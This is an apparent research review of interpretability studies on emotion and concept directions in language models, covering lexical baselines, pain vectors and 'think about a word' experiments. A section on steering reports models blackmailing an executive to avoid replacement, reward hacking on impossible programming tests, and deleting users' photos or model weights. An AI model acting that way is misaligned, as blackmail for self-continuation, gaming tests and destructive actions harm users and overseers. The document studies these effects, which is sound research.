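Banning the emotion word makes so little difference because a writer who can't use "desperate" has to describe desperate circumstances, using words that occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. In one of the original stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Suppose ten words in a 100-word story score 3 on the "desperate" direction and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.3. If "desperate" itself scores 8, replacing one of the neutral words with it would raise the average only to 0.38.

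The stories might be unusual, since a model wrote them to get around the ban. Barenholtz therefore repeated the test on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82 on all comments and 0.78 to 0.81 after Barenholtz removed the comments, about a quarter, that contained an emotion word or a closely related word.

Barenholtz did not run a language model on the twelve-emotion stories, so these figures don't show how far Claude's vectors would beat the word averages. The stories also differ from the originals in their author and number, and Jeong (2026) notes in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* that the way researchers elicit an emotion can shift the extracted direction. Still, the result shows that a vector's success on stories without the emotion word can't rule out a lexical explanation.

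Barenholtz found something similar for the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. Averaged word vectors explained 42% to 59% of the variance, compared with 78% to 91% for Llama-2 models. Static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name, explained 79% for coordinates, about as much as Pythia-2.8B, and 80% for death years, about as much as Llama-2-7B.

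### Pain and its distance from fear

For pain, Barenholtz could use the original sentences, which came from *The Pain Axis* (2026). In that paper, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, 100 about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and 100 controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and they read the activation at the colon. The pain vector was the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for all the controls, with the main directions of variation among the controls removed. They worded one version of the sentences freely and made another from templates in which only one or two key words changed.

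| Pain against | Averaged word vectors (AUROC) | 25 language models (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in free wording | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Controls from templates | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Everyday statements | 0.82 to 0.88 | Separated in every model |
| Intense positive experiences | 0.66 to 0.71 | Separated in every model |

The language models do better throughout, although their figures come from the best of many layers and a static embedding has only one. The difference may be largest for intense positive experiences, where the word averages do only moderately well. An earlier review counted keywords in the same sentences, reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 for free wording, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. That conclusion was premature, because static embeddings close about half the gap between keywords and language models.

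Tagliabue and colleagues also wrote sentences about injuries that cause no pain, to check whether their vector measured injury. In all 25 models, these sentences scored lower than the pain sentences. Barenholtz found that word averages also place them well below the pain sentences, so the lower scores don't show by themselves that the models had registered the absence of pain. An average cannot apply "no" to "pain", so its lower scores must come from the sentences' other vocabulary or from the small contribution of the negative words themselves.

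The case for a representation of pain in particular also relied on a low cosine between the pain and fear vectors, 0.12 on average. Tagliabue and colleagues later showed that this figure depends on what they subtract. In a simplified version, suppose sentences about pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events all have 1 unit of distress. Each of these four types of sentence also has 1 unit along its own direction, as do sentences about bodily sensation, which have no distress. Neutral sentences have 0 units along every direction, and all the directions are perpendicular.

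Subtract the neutral sentences, and pain consists of distress plus its own direction, and fear of distress plus its own. They share one of two equal components, so their cosine is 0.5. But the original pain vector subtracts the average of all five controls, three of which contain distress. This leaves pain with only 0.4 units of distress, and gives it −0.2 along the direction specific to fear and along those of the other three non-neutral controls. If the fear vector still subtracts only neutral sentences, the dot product is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the cosine is

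$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1.32}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.12$$

Nothing about the model has changed. Subtracting all five controls from both vectors gives 0.11. The measured cosines follow the same pattern, in language models and in static embeddings:

| Subtracted from pain | Subtracted from the other emotion | Fear: simplified example | Fear: language models, average | Fear: static embeddings | Negative emotion: language models, average | Negative emotion: static embeddings |
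|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | Neutral sentences | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| All controls | Neutral sentences | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| All controls | All controls | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Subtracting the controls still makes sense for detecting pain, because it separates pain from fear more clearly. In the example, the vector that subtracts only neutral sentences has a dot product of 2 with a pain sentence and 1 with a fear sentence, while the vector that subtracts all the controls has dot products of 1.4 and 0.2. But the low cosine between pain and fear results from the researcher's choice of what to subtract, so it is poor evidence that the model itself represents them separately. The overlap between pain and sadness is harder to explain by word associations, because the cosine averages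 0.38 in the language models but is only 0.10 to 0.19 in static embeddings.

### What the layers add to the token embeddings

Static embeddings are trained differently from the language model, so a difference in performance may reflect the training text or the length of the vectors as much as context. A cleaner comparison uses the model's own token embeddings, the vectors it starts with before any layer has run. Hollowell (2026) made this comparison in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, using the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories from the original prompt, extracted 171 vectors from layer 31 of 46, and then applied the same method to the token embeddings of those stories.

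| Measure | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to layer 31's table of cosines between emotions | 0.88 | 1 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the geometry is present before the model has combined any two words. The token embeddings' table of cosines is almost as similar to layer 31's as the tables from roughly the first twenty layers are, with a similarity of 0.89 to 0.90. The similarity then rises quickly, averaging 0.98 across layers 22 to 26 and 0.999 across layers 27 to 34. The vectors start to point towards the words for their emotions at about the same depth. When Hollowell scored Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens with each vector, the median rank of the emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 at layer 22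 to 5,400 at layer 23.

Arousal is the clearest addition to what word associations can reproduce. Its correlation with human ratings stabilizes only from layer 27 onward, and even there it depends on including many emotions. The median correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, and Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

This is an easy test for the token embeddings because each emotion vector averages 1,200 stories. Context may change a word's contribution in opposite directions in different stories, and averaging would hide those changes. The similarity of 0.88 therefore describes how emotions relate to one another on average, and a reading for a single text could depend much more on the model's layers.

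Hollowell also searched 47,274 documents from other sources (about 25 million tokens) for the token that gave each vector its highest reading. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. In 36 cases it was a numeral inside a placeholder such as NAME_1, which replaced a person's name in anonymised chats. Some of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and one, from a combustion engine patent, scored highly for both.

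Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66% of the time, so extreme readings partly reflect something generic about the model's activations. The emotion vectors do respond to emotional text. Most of their top passages were emotionally apt, and every vector gave higher average readings on its own stories than on ordinary text. But the single highest token is a poor guide to where the emotion is or which emotion it is. Eight of ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same numeral in the same document, and sixteen vectors for kinds of fear shared most of their top passages.

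The peaks also count against a simple version of the lexical explanation, in which an emotion vector detects the emotion's word. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents (twenty per vector) contained the emotion's word, and the reading peaked on that word in nine of those 148. Unlike a static embedding, attention can move information about a passage to punctuation or a name.

### Changing the meaning while keeping the words

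Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests edit the input to change the concept while keeping the words nearly the same, which is the best reply to Barenholtz. In one, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading is about the same for both doses in early layers but higher for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose in later layers, most clearly at the colon before the answer.

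The message has 25 words, so changing the dose moves the average of its word vectors by one twenty-fifth of the difference between the vectors for "1000mg" and "8000mg". If the embedding has no entry for either, the average doesn't change. The model must have combined the number with the drug. Word associations could still explain this if large doses of painkillers occur near words for danger in the training text, and Barenholtz allows that language models may learn richer associations in context. But an association that depends on the dose, the drug and the request together is hard to distinguish from understanding the message, so this version of the lexical explanation makes few predictions of its own.

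A reading that depends on context could still measure several things. The user isn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the higher reading over the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation. The reading at the colon may reflect a planned warning. The Tylenol test cannot distinguish fear from danger, or either from preparing a concerned reply.

Any method that ignores word order would fail two further tests. When a user says they are not feeling an emotion, early layers still give a high reading at the emotion word, but the reading falls almost to zero by the late layers. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions. When the text later refers back to one of them, for example as "her", the reading for that person's emotion rises in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. Swapping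 the two emotions doesn't change the average of the word vectors, so that average can't show which person has which emotion.

This result is also evidence against indiscriminate priming, in which every earlier emotion word would raise the readings at later tokens. But the emotion words appear in these texts, so the model might either represent the concept of the person's emotion or use attention to retrieve the right word from earlier in the text. The readings are also generally local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no vector that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation.

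The pain study has a similar result. The pain vector responds to harm directed at the model but not to users describing their own suffering, while the fear and negative-emotion vectors do the opposite. A single good-to-bad scale can't explain that difference. Word associations might, because people use different words to attack a chatbot than to describe grief. Barenholtz did not run the baseline on these conversations.

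### What steering adds

Static embeddings can't be compared with language models on steering, because they have no behaviour to change. Sofroniew and colleagues first asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's reading and the original ratings predicted how much adding the vector would change them (*r* = 0.85). The results from reading the vectors and from adding them therefore support each other, although a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of the pattern.

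They also steered an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Steering strength is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's average length.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |
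| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |

On seven programming tasks that no honest solution could complete, the rate of reward hacking (passing the tests by a trick) rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Over the same range, the "calm" vector reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%. An emotion's valence alone doesn't predict its effect. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. "Angry" increased it at low strength but reduced it at higher strength, partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten with.

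In one transcript, steering with the "desperate" vector made the model cheat on a programming task, with no visible sign of desperation in what it wrote. This is hard to explain if the vector is only a set of associated words, because adding it should then have made those words more common, and it apparently didn't.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) uses the same observation to argue against the emotional interpretation. Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as an agent running out of options, and that the vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language. Adding "desperate" would then make the model act as if it had few options left, without necessarily making it sound upset. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, the behaviour should be visibly desperate. That seems too strict, since people can hide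 desperation, and in the blackmail test the same vector did make the model's reasoning frantic. But the objection to inferring emotion from the vector's effects still holds, because a vector extracted from stories about desperate people will contain their situation as well as their emotion, and adding it adds both.

Steering a model with the pain vector can produce behaviour that the vector's label would not lead us to expect. Tagliabue and colleagues let Qwen 2.5 models choose between buttons, some of which deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own. Steered or fine-tuned models chose these deletions in 51% to 94% of trials, even when the button offered nothing in return, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because random vectors and a fear vector of the same length had much weaker effects, and the 32-billion-parameter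 model answered factual questions as accurately as before. But something in pain should try to make it stop, and these models chose harm that brought no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the vector disrupts the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them try to escape.

A model can also respond strongly when a large amount of a direction is added to its activations, even if that direction plays little part in its ordinary answers. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. Simple classifiers that saw only the readings along these directions could tell positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing part of the activation along the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing an equally large part along random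 directions. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Seven random directions contain only a small part of an activation, so the matched removals were small and the test may understate how much the models rely on emotion. Even so, the test gives no evidence that the models' answers depend on these directions nearly as much as the classifiers' accuracy would suggest.

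## Experiments that tell a model to think about a word

A story about an unpaid bill contains many words that could raise the reading on a "desperate" vector. A simpler test has the model copy an unrelated sentence and varies only what the model is told to think about while copying. The model might be told to think about aquariums while copying a sentence about a clock. If the reading on the "aquariums" vector rises, the copied sentence can't be the reason. The word "aquariums" in the instruction still could be, and it also appears in an instruction not to think about aquariums.

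### The copying task

Lindsey first published this experiment in 2025, in the web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, testing nine Claude models from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The prompt gives the model a sentence to write, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and adds "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence". The comparison prompt has "Don't think about aquariums" instead. Both include an instruction to write nothing else. Lindsey randomly paired words from a list of 50 with sentences from another list of 50. The words include both concrete ones, such as "milk", and abstract ones, such as "secrecy".

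Each reading is the cosine between the activation at one token of the reply and the word's vector, which comes from the "Tell me about aquariums" method. The reply is the same sentence in both conditions, so any difference in the readings must come from the prompt. To compare models, Lindsey averaged the cosines over the sentence's tokens.

Every model had a higher reading with "think" than with "don't think". The reading was always above baseline with "think", and in most models it was above baseline with "don't think" too. The gap between the two readings was typically larger in the earlier, less capable models. It varied considerably across words and sentences and appeared mainly in the second half of the layers.

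Lindsey also tried prompts that give no order but describe what will happen if the model thinks about aquariums while writing. In these prompts, the model will be rewarded or punished, the user will be happy or sad, or the user will donate to charity or to terrorist organisations. The results were very similar to those for the direct instructions. None of these prompts includes an instruction not to think about aquariums, so a negated instruction can't fully explain the lower readings.

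Another set of prompts checks whether any positive or negative remark about the word would have the same effect. In one pair, the user says that there is, or is no, such thing as aquariums. In another, the user says they do or don't often think about them. The gaps were much smaller or absent. The most useful control changes one word of the reward prompt, so that the reward or punishment depends on whether "I" (the user) think about aquariums, instead of "you" (the model).

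A word-by-word explanation can't account for that result. If each word of the prompt added a fixed amount to the reading, as in an average of static word embeddings, replacing "rewarded" with "punished" would lower the reading equally in both prompts. Lindsey found a clear gap between "rewarded" and "punished" with "you", and a weak one or none with "I". So the model must combine who will do the thinking with whether it will be rewarded or punished.

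### What the word's presence contributes

Both of Lindsey's main prompts contain the word, so an equal amount of priming in each cancels out of the gap between them. The gap is good evidence that the instruction matters, but it can't show how much of the "think" reading is priming. Suppose two models had these average readings:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Word absent | 0 | 0 |
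| Word mentioned, no instruction | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "Don't think about" the word | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| "Think about" the word | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Models A and B both have a gap of 0.04 between the "think" and "don't think" readings. Merely mentioning the word produces 80% of the "think" reading in model A but only 20% in model B.

In July 2026, researchers repeated the experiment in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. With Lindsey's words and sentences, readings for "think" were above baseline in every model, while readings for "don't think" were near baseline but often slightly positive. The gap was somewhat smaller for the incentives and much smaller for the control prompts.

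That last result doesn't count against priming, because both prompts in each control pair mention the word. If model A scored 0.08 for both "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums", the gap would be zero, but the priming would be no weaker. The controls show only that a favourable remark about a word isn't enough to produce the difference.

Measuring the priming requires a prompt without the word. Another researcher repeated the experiment in Gemma 3 27B and added a prompt that only asked the model to write the sentence. Compared with this prompt, telling the model not to think about the word raised the reading at most a tenth as much as telling it to think about the word.

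*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* reports much the same result for 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using 10 concepts and 50 sentences. It compares the reading under each instruction with the reading under a prompt that has no instruction, and divides the difference by the model's ordinary variation. "Think" raised the reading almost everywhere, often by a lot. "Don't think" left it at about the same level as no instruction in almost every model, even though the study used the layer that showed the most suppression.

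In these open models, most of the "think" reading depends on the instruction. Mentioning the word could still have an effect by itself. For example, the mention might raise the reading by 0.03 and the prohibition lower it by 0.03, which would look the same as no priming. A prompt that mentions the word without saying whether to think about it would distinguish these cases, but neither comparison includes one.

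In the same 25-model study, prompts also told models to think about the concept "at intensity *k* out of 4", with *k* from 1 to 4. In most model families, the reading rose with *k*. All four prompts contain the concept's word, so its presence can't explain the increase. But telling a model to think "intensely" about the concept raised the reading in some models and lowered it in others.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, adapted the task to images. They showed Gemma 3 27B a picture of one object and had it write "This is a photo of a..." with that object's name. They told it to imagine a second object while it wrote, told it not to think about that object, or did not mention that object. At layers 37 to 61 of 62, the reading for the second object was higher with "imagine" than with "do not think" for 95% to 99% of their 150 concepts. The reading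 for an unrelated third object was higher with "imagine" for 35% to 59% of concepts, so the instruction did not simply raise the readings for all concepts.

They also replaced the usual vector with one made from pictures, by averaging the activations over the image tokens for a picture of the object and subtracting the average for all the pictures. "Imagine" still gave the higher reading for 85% to 93% of concepts at layers 37 to 53. This is evidence that the effect isn't confined to vectors made from prompts containing the word, though the model may well represent an object's name when it sees a picture of it. The percentages count how often one reading was higher than the other, so a small but consistent difference could produce them.

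The probe study *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) seems at first to find much more priming. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Some prompts also told it to include a white bear, some told it not to mention one, and the rest did neither. They trained probes to detect 17 such concepts and left out replies that used a forbidden word. When they averaged each activation over all the tokens, the probe's average score at layer 1 was 0.79 for the forbidden concept, 0.76 for the requested one and 0.16 when the prompt didn't bring it up.

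Those averages include the prompt, which contains the word itself. At layer 1 the model has done little more than read its tokens, so a probe that scores highly there is probably detecting the word in the prompt. When Ramnauth and Scassellati used only the last token, the effect of the prohibition peaked within roughly the first four layers and then faded, while the effect of a request to include the concept lasted into the later layers. The fading is compatible with the Gemma result, in which a forbidden word leaves little trace in the later layers.

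The probes also responded when the prompt prohibited "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead of naming the bear, with a layer-1 score of 0.66. Ramnauth and Scassellati take this as evidence that the effect isn't only a response to particular words. But Barenholtz's results for emotion stories suggest that descriptions that avoid a word tend to contain closely associated words, which weakens this control.

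### When a mention is almost enough

The Jacobian lens, which ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, gives a different picture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking of something in a category, such as citrus fruits, or working out an expression, such as 3² − 2. In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in lines of text it was reading. For the first two tasks, Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as positive if the lens ranked the target first at any position in any layer.

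Without an instruction to think about the target, it appeared on about 0% of trials. With the instruction, it appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. If the prompt included a statement that the target was irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often, but the rate was not zero.

An appendix adds the missing condition, a prompt that names the target without giving any instruction about it. It also adds strong prohibitions such as "whatever you do, do not think about" the target. Gurnee and colleagues used five to eight wordings for each condition. In the category and arithmetic tasks, a bare mention put the target at the top on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it raised that rate only modestly. The prohibition gave roughly the same rate as a bare mention. Calling the target irrelevant lowered the rate well below that in every model.

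The character-counting task gave different results in every condition. Its score was the fraction of top-ranked numbers that matched the line's true width. In Opus 4.5, the score ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt asked for the count. A model can't do this task just by repeating part of the prompt, and some prompts were vague about what to count.

| Experiment | Word absent | "Don't think" | Bare mention |
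|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, nine Claude models | No such prompt | Above baseline in most models | Positive and negative mentions differ little or not at all |
| Replication in 14 open models | No direct comparison | Near baseline, often slightly above | Positive and negative mentions differ little |
| Replication in Gemma 3 27B | Reference level | Barely above the reference | No such prompt |
| *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, 25 open models | Reference level | About the reference level | No such prompt |
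| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude models | Target at the top on almost no trials | About as often as with a bare mention | Target at the top on most trials |

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. A trial counts as positive if the target ranks first even once in the reply, whereas the cosine experiments average over the reply. Suppose a ten-token sentence and 15 layers give 150 places, and merely mentioning the target makes it rank first in 1% of them. If the places were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If an instruction to think about the target raised the 1% to 5%, the chance would be almost 100%, so a fivefold effect would look modest. Real layers and tokens aren't independent, but the score still compresses differences once success is common.

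The two measures also reflect different parts of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors with the "Tell me about" recipe and found that typically only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance lies in the J-space, the part that a few J-lens directions can reproduce. A cosine with the whole vector therefore mostly reflects the part outside the J-space.

Instructions may have little effect on activations outside the J-space. In another appendix, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They also used a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, and its reading stayed within about one standard deviation of the usual level. Across this and three similar tests, text that really had the property moved such probes by three to six standard deviations.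 But these probes measure what kind of text the model is reading, and there is no obvious reason for an instruction to imagine something to change that. A concept the model holds in mind while copying text might behave differently.

Another possible reason is that mentioning a word may have more effect in Claude than in the open models, since most of Lindsey's Claude models were also above baseline for "don't think". Wording seems to matter less for the cosine. In the tests on 14 models, none of the "concentrate", "irrelevant" and strong "don't think" prompts from the J-lens study gave more control over the cosine than Lindsey's original pair.

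Copying a given sentence may make suppression easier. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, put various kinds of text after an instruction not to mention something and measured how strongly the forbidden concept came back. Longer or more meaningful text strengthened the rebound, while repetition helped suppress it. Copying is close to repetition, so a low "don't think" reading may not carry over to a model writing freely. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test the same model with a prompt that lacks the word, a prompt that only mentions it, and each of the two instructions, and score all four with both measures.

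Priming in the narrow sense can't explain all of the J-lens results. When the model was told to think about 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the top tokens at one position changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. Neither nine nor seven appears in the expression, so the model must have calculated them, although copying the sentence didn't require it to.

A question can have a similar effect without naming the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after two different questions. When they asked it to predict the next word, it answered with an adjective, but no form of the word "adjective" appeared near the top of the J-lens within the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, a form of the word appeared there at three positions. This is better evidence against priming than against output planning, because the model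 was about to answer "adjective".

### Choosing a baseline

Whether a "don't think" instruction leaves a concept "above baseline" depends on the baseline, and zero is a poor baseline for a cosine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the cosines between "Tell me about" vectors for different words in Gemma 3 27B average 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. Cosines between random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 1/√5376, or about 0.014. If an activation pointed exactly along the vector for "bread", its cosine with the vector for an unrelated word could easily be 0.28 or −0.28.

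Lindsey's comparison with unrelated words takes account of this spread, but how much the target word stands out depends on what the plotted band represents. In the Gemma replication, the range within one standard deviation of the average for 99 comparison words was far wider than the difference between "think" and "don't think". A 95% interval for the average itself would extend only about a fifth of a standard deviation either way. A rise of half a standard deviation would therefore be well outside that interval but well within the one-standard-deviation range.

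The interval for the average can be used to judge whether an instruction tends to raise a reading. Someone who wants to infer from a single reading for "blood" that the model is thinking about blood needs to know how much unrelated readings vary. The cosine in Gemma is a weak detector by that standard, even though the instruction does raise it on average.

The Gemma replication avoided much of this variation by comparing each word and sentence with itself:

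$$\Delta(w,s) = \cos_{\text{think}}(w,s) - \cos_{\text{no mention}}(w,s)$$

Here *w* is the word and *s* is the sentence. Suppose the readings without the word are 0.10 for one combination of word and sentence and −0.10 for another, and "think" adds 0.02 to each. The raw readings, 0.12 and −0.08, are too far apart to show much, but both differences are 0.02. The subtraction removes any accidental similarity between the sentence and the vector. It doesn't remove a general effect of being told to think about something, so the unrelated object in the image experiment is a useful further control.

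Gemma models are also harder to measure because a few numbers in their activations are enormous and dominate the cosine between the activation and the concept vector. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 2, 2), and the activation over some token is (100, 1, −1) without the concept and (101, 3, 1) with it. The concept has added one full copy of its vector, but the cosine rises only from 0.33 to 0.36. If the average activation for ordinary copying is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it first leaves (0, 1, −1) and (1, 3, 1), whose cosines with the concept vector are 0 and 0.90.

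The researchers who tested 14 models used this correction, called centring, for Gemma. They estimated the average from 50 prompts that asked only for a sentence, so it contained nothing about the target concept. Their Gemma results were very noisy without centring, but the other model families didn't need it. The person who ran the single-model replication thought the effect was weaker than in Claude because the models' activations probably differ in size. The enormous components explain this at least as well, since they shrink any change in an uncentred cosine. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* avoids the problem by subtracting one projection from another, which cancels any large component that stays constant.

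The size of the effect also depends on how the vector is made. In the Gemma replication, "Tell me about" vectors were poor at distinguishing text about a concept from unrelated text when the concept wasn't named. Vectors made from activations over the word itself, in four short sentences, did better and usually showed a larger effect of the instruction, though the direction of the effect was the same with both. All the replication's plotted results use the vectors made from the word itself.

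The last choice is how to handle trials where the model doesn't copy the sentence exactly. Gemma changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials (28%) but in only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" trials. Most of the changed sentences included the concept. The replication excluded these trials because a high reading is unsurprising when the model is writing about the concept. This left 1,784 word–sentence pairs, all of them cases where the instruction was too weak to affect the writing, so the average effect probably looks smaller than it is.

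The researchers who tested 14 models instead supplied the correct sentence as the model's reply and measured activations over it, which let them keep every trial, including those in which the model would have written something else. They found that Gemma gave the correct sentence a high probability when they excluded its final token. At the end of the sentence, models told to "think" often predicted a comma, or something similar, and more text. This may explain many of the 712 changes, since a model writing freely can add the concept after the comma.

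In all four failures with "don't think", the sentence to copy happened to contain the forbidden concept, and Gemma paraphrased it. Told not to think about bread, it turned "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" into a sentence about "warm material" in a "heated compartment". It had to identify the bread to avoid naming it, so a low average reading for "don't think" doesn't show that the model can't represent the concept when the task requires it.

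### Attention as the mechanism

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey proposes a simple way in which an instruction could raise a reading. An attention head gives the current token a list of numbers called a query and each earlier token another list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that token. Apart from a scaling factor, the share of attention going to the token for "aquariums" is

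$$a = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* the key for "aquariums", and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can attend to.

Heads that attend a little to every token would produce only ordinary priming. Lindsey suggests that the model also computes how much attention each part of the text deserves and stores the result in its keys, as a tag that attracts or repels attention. "Think about aquariums" would get a tag that attracts attention, and "don't think about aquariums" would get one that attracts it less or repels it.

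For example, suppose "aquariums" and 50 other tokens all have a match score of 0. The word then receives 1/51 of the attention, or 2%. A tag that raises the word's score to 2 increases its share to 13%, and one that lowers the score to −2 reduces its share to 0.3%. If the reading follows the share of attention, the same mechanism produces a low reading for a bare mention, a high one for "think" and almost none for "don't think".

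If the tag reflects a general judgement of what matters, the hypothesis also explains why incentives work about as well as orders. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that requests to think about a topic use it too. If so, "thinking about" aquariums in this experiment is partly a form of priming, in which the model retrieves the word from the prompt and the instruction controls how strongly it does so.

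Fetching a word should take less computation than calculating an answer, because a model can look up a concept such as "citrus fruits" again at any token but has to work out the answer to an arithmetic problem. Another result from Gurnee and colleagues fits this. When they asked a model to hold two concepts in mind while copying, the concepts hardly affected each other. When they paired a concept with an arithmetic problem, the answer reached the top five J-lens tokens somewhere in the reply on 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the problem was alone. The pairing affected the concept less than it affected the answer.

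There is little direct evidence about attention, and it only partly supports the hypothesis. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, on average, Llama's attention to the tokens naming a concept was slightly lower when it was told not to mention the concept than when it was told to include it. Some heads in the middle layers showed the opposite pattern, with attention up to 0.068 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may need such heads to keep track of what it must avoid. Mann and colleagues likewise traced the rebound of forbidden words to a few heads in the middle layers. Neither study compares "think" with "don't think" during copying, and neither identifies a tag. To test the hypothesis, researchers could hold attention to the concept's word fixed and see whether the gap disappears.

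A reader's comment on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* suggests that the model might instead represent the task, with something like "side topic: bread, requested strength: 4", and adjust its activations accordingly. "Don't think about bread" might then produce a representation of bread as something to avoid, along a different direction from the usual bread vector. The reading would return to baseline even though the model still represented bread. The study's authors replied that such a representation would be within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. However, it would make a low reading weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

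### Whether larger models do it better

The replication in 14 models found the effect even in one with 270 million parameters. If holding a word in mind required an advanced ability to monitor one's own states, the effect should be weak or missing in models that small. To compare sizes, the researchers took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest, divided it by its standard deviation across the 50 sentences, and averaged over the words. The result had no clear trend with model size in either the Qwen or the Gemma family. The researchers concluded that a simple mechanism such as attention tagging was a more likely explanation than metacognition, meaning the model's awareness of its own processing.

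Size didn't predict the results in the 25-model study either. Its overall score combines how well a model raises a concept, suppresses it, adjusts its intensity and confines it to particular parts of the sentence or particular layers. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect control. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, scored highest, and the two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored lowest.

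These results are evidence that the effect doesn't require a large or highly capable model. They are much weaker evidence for attention tagging, since a small model could represent a side topic in some other way. They also don't show that all the models use the same mechanism. A large model might fetch the word as a small one does and also use it in ways that the cosine doesn't measure.

The measurements could also miss a trend with model size. If the gap and its variation between sentences both doubled as models grew, the standardised gap would stay the same. Each family has only a few models, and they differ in more than size. Using the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues did find that larger Claude models tended to represent the target more often when told to think about it. However, that score also counts calculated answers, which larger models are more likely to get right.

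Training may matter more than size. In two Olmo models, the overall control score rose from between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in training on ordinary text to about 0.38 by the end of that stage, then changed little. As far as the researchers know, nothing in Olmo's training targets this kind of control. In the Tulu models, a later stage that trains on preferences between pairs of answers reduced the gap at both sizes tested. In five of the seven families in the 25-model study, the newest model had the lowest score. Lindsey similarly found larger gaps in older Claude models.

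## Whether the reading is a plan to say the word

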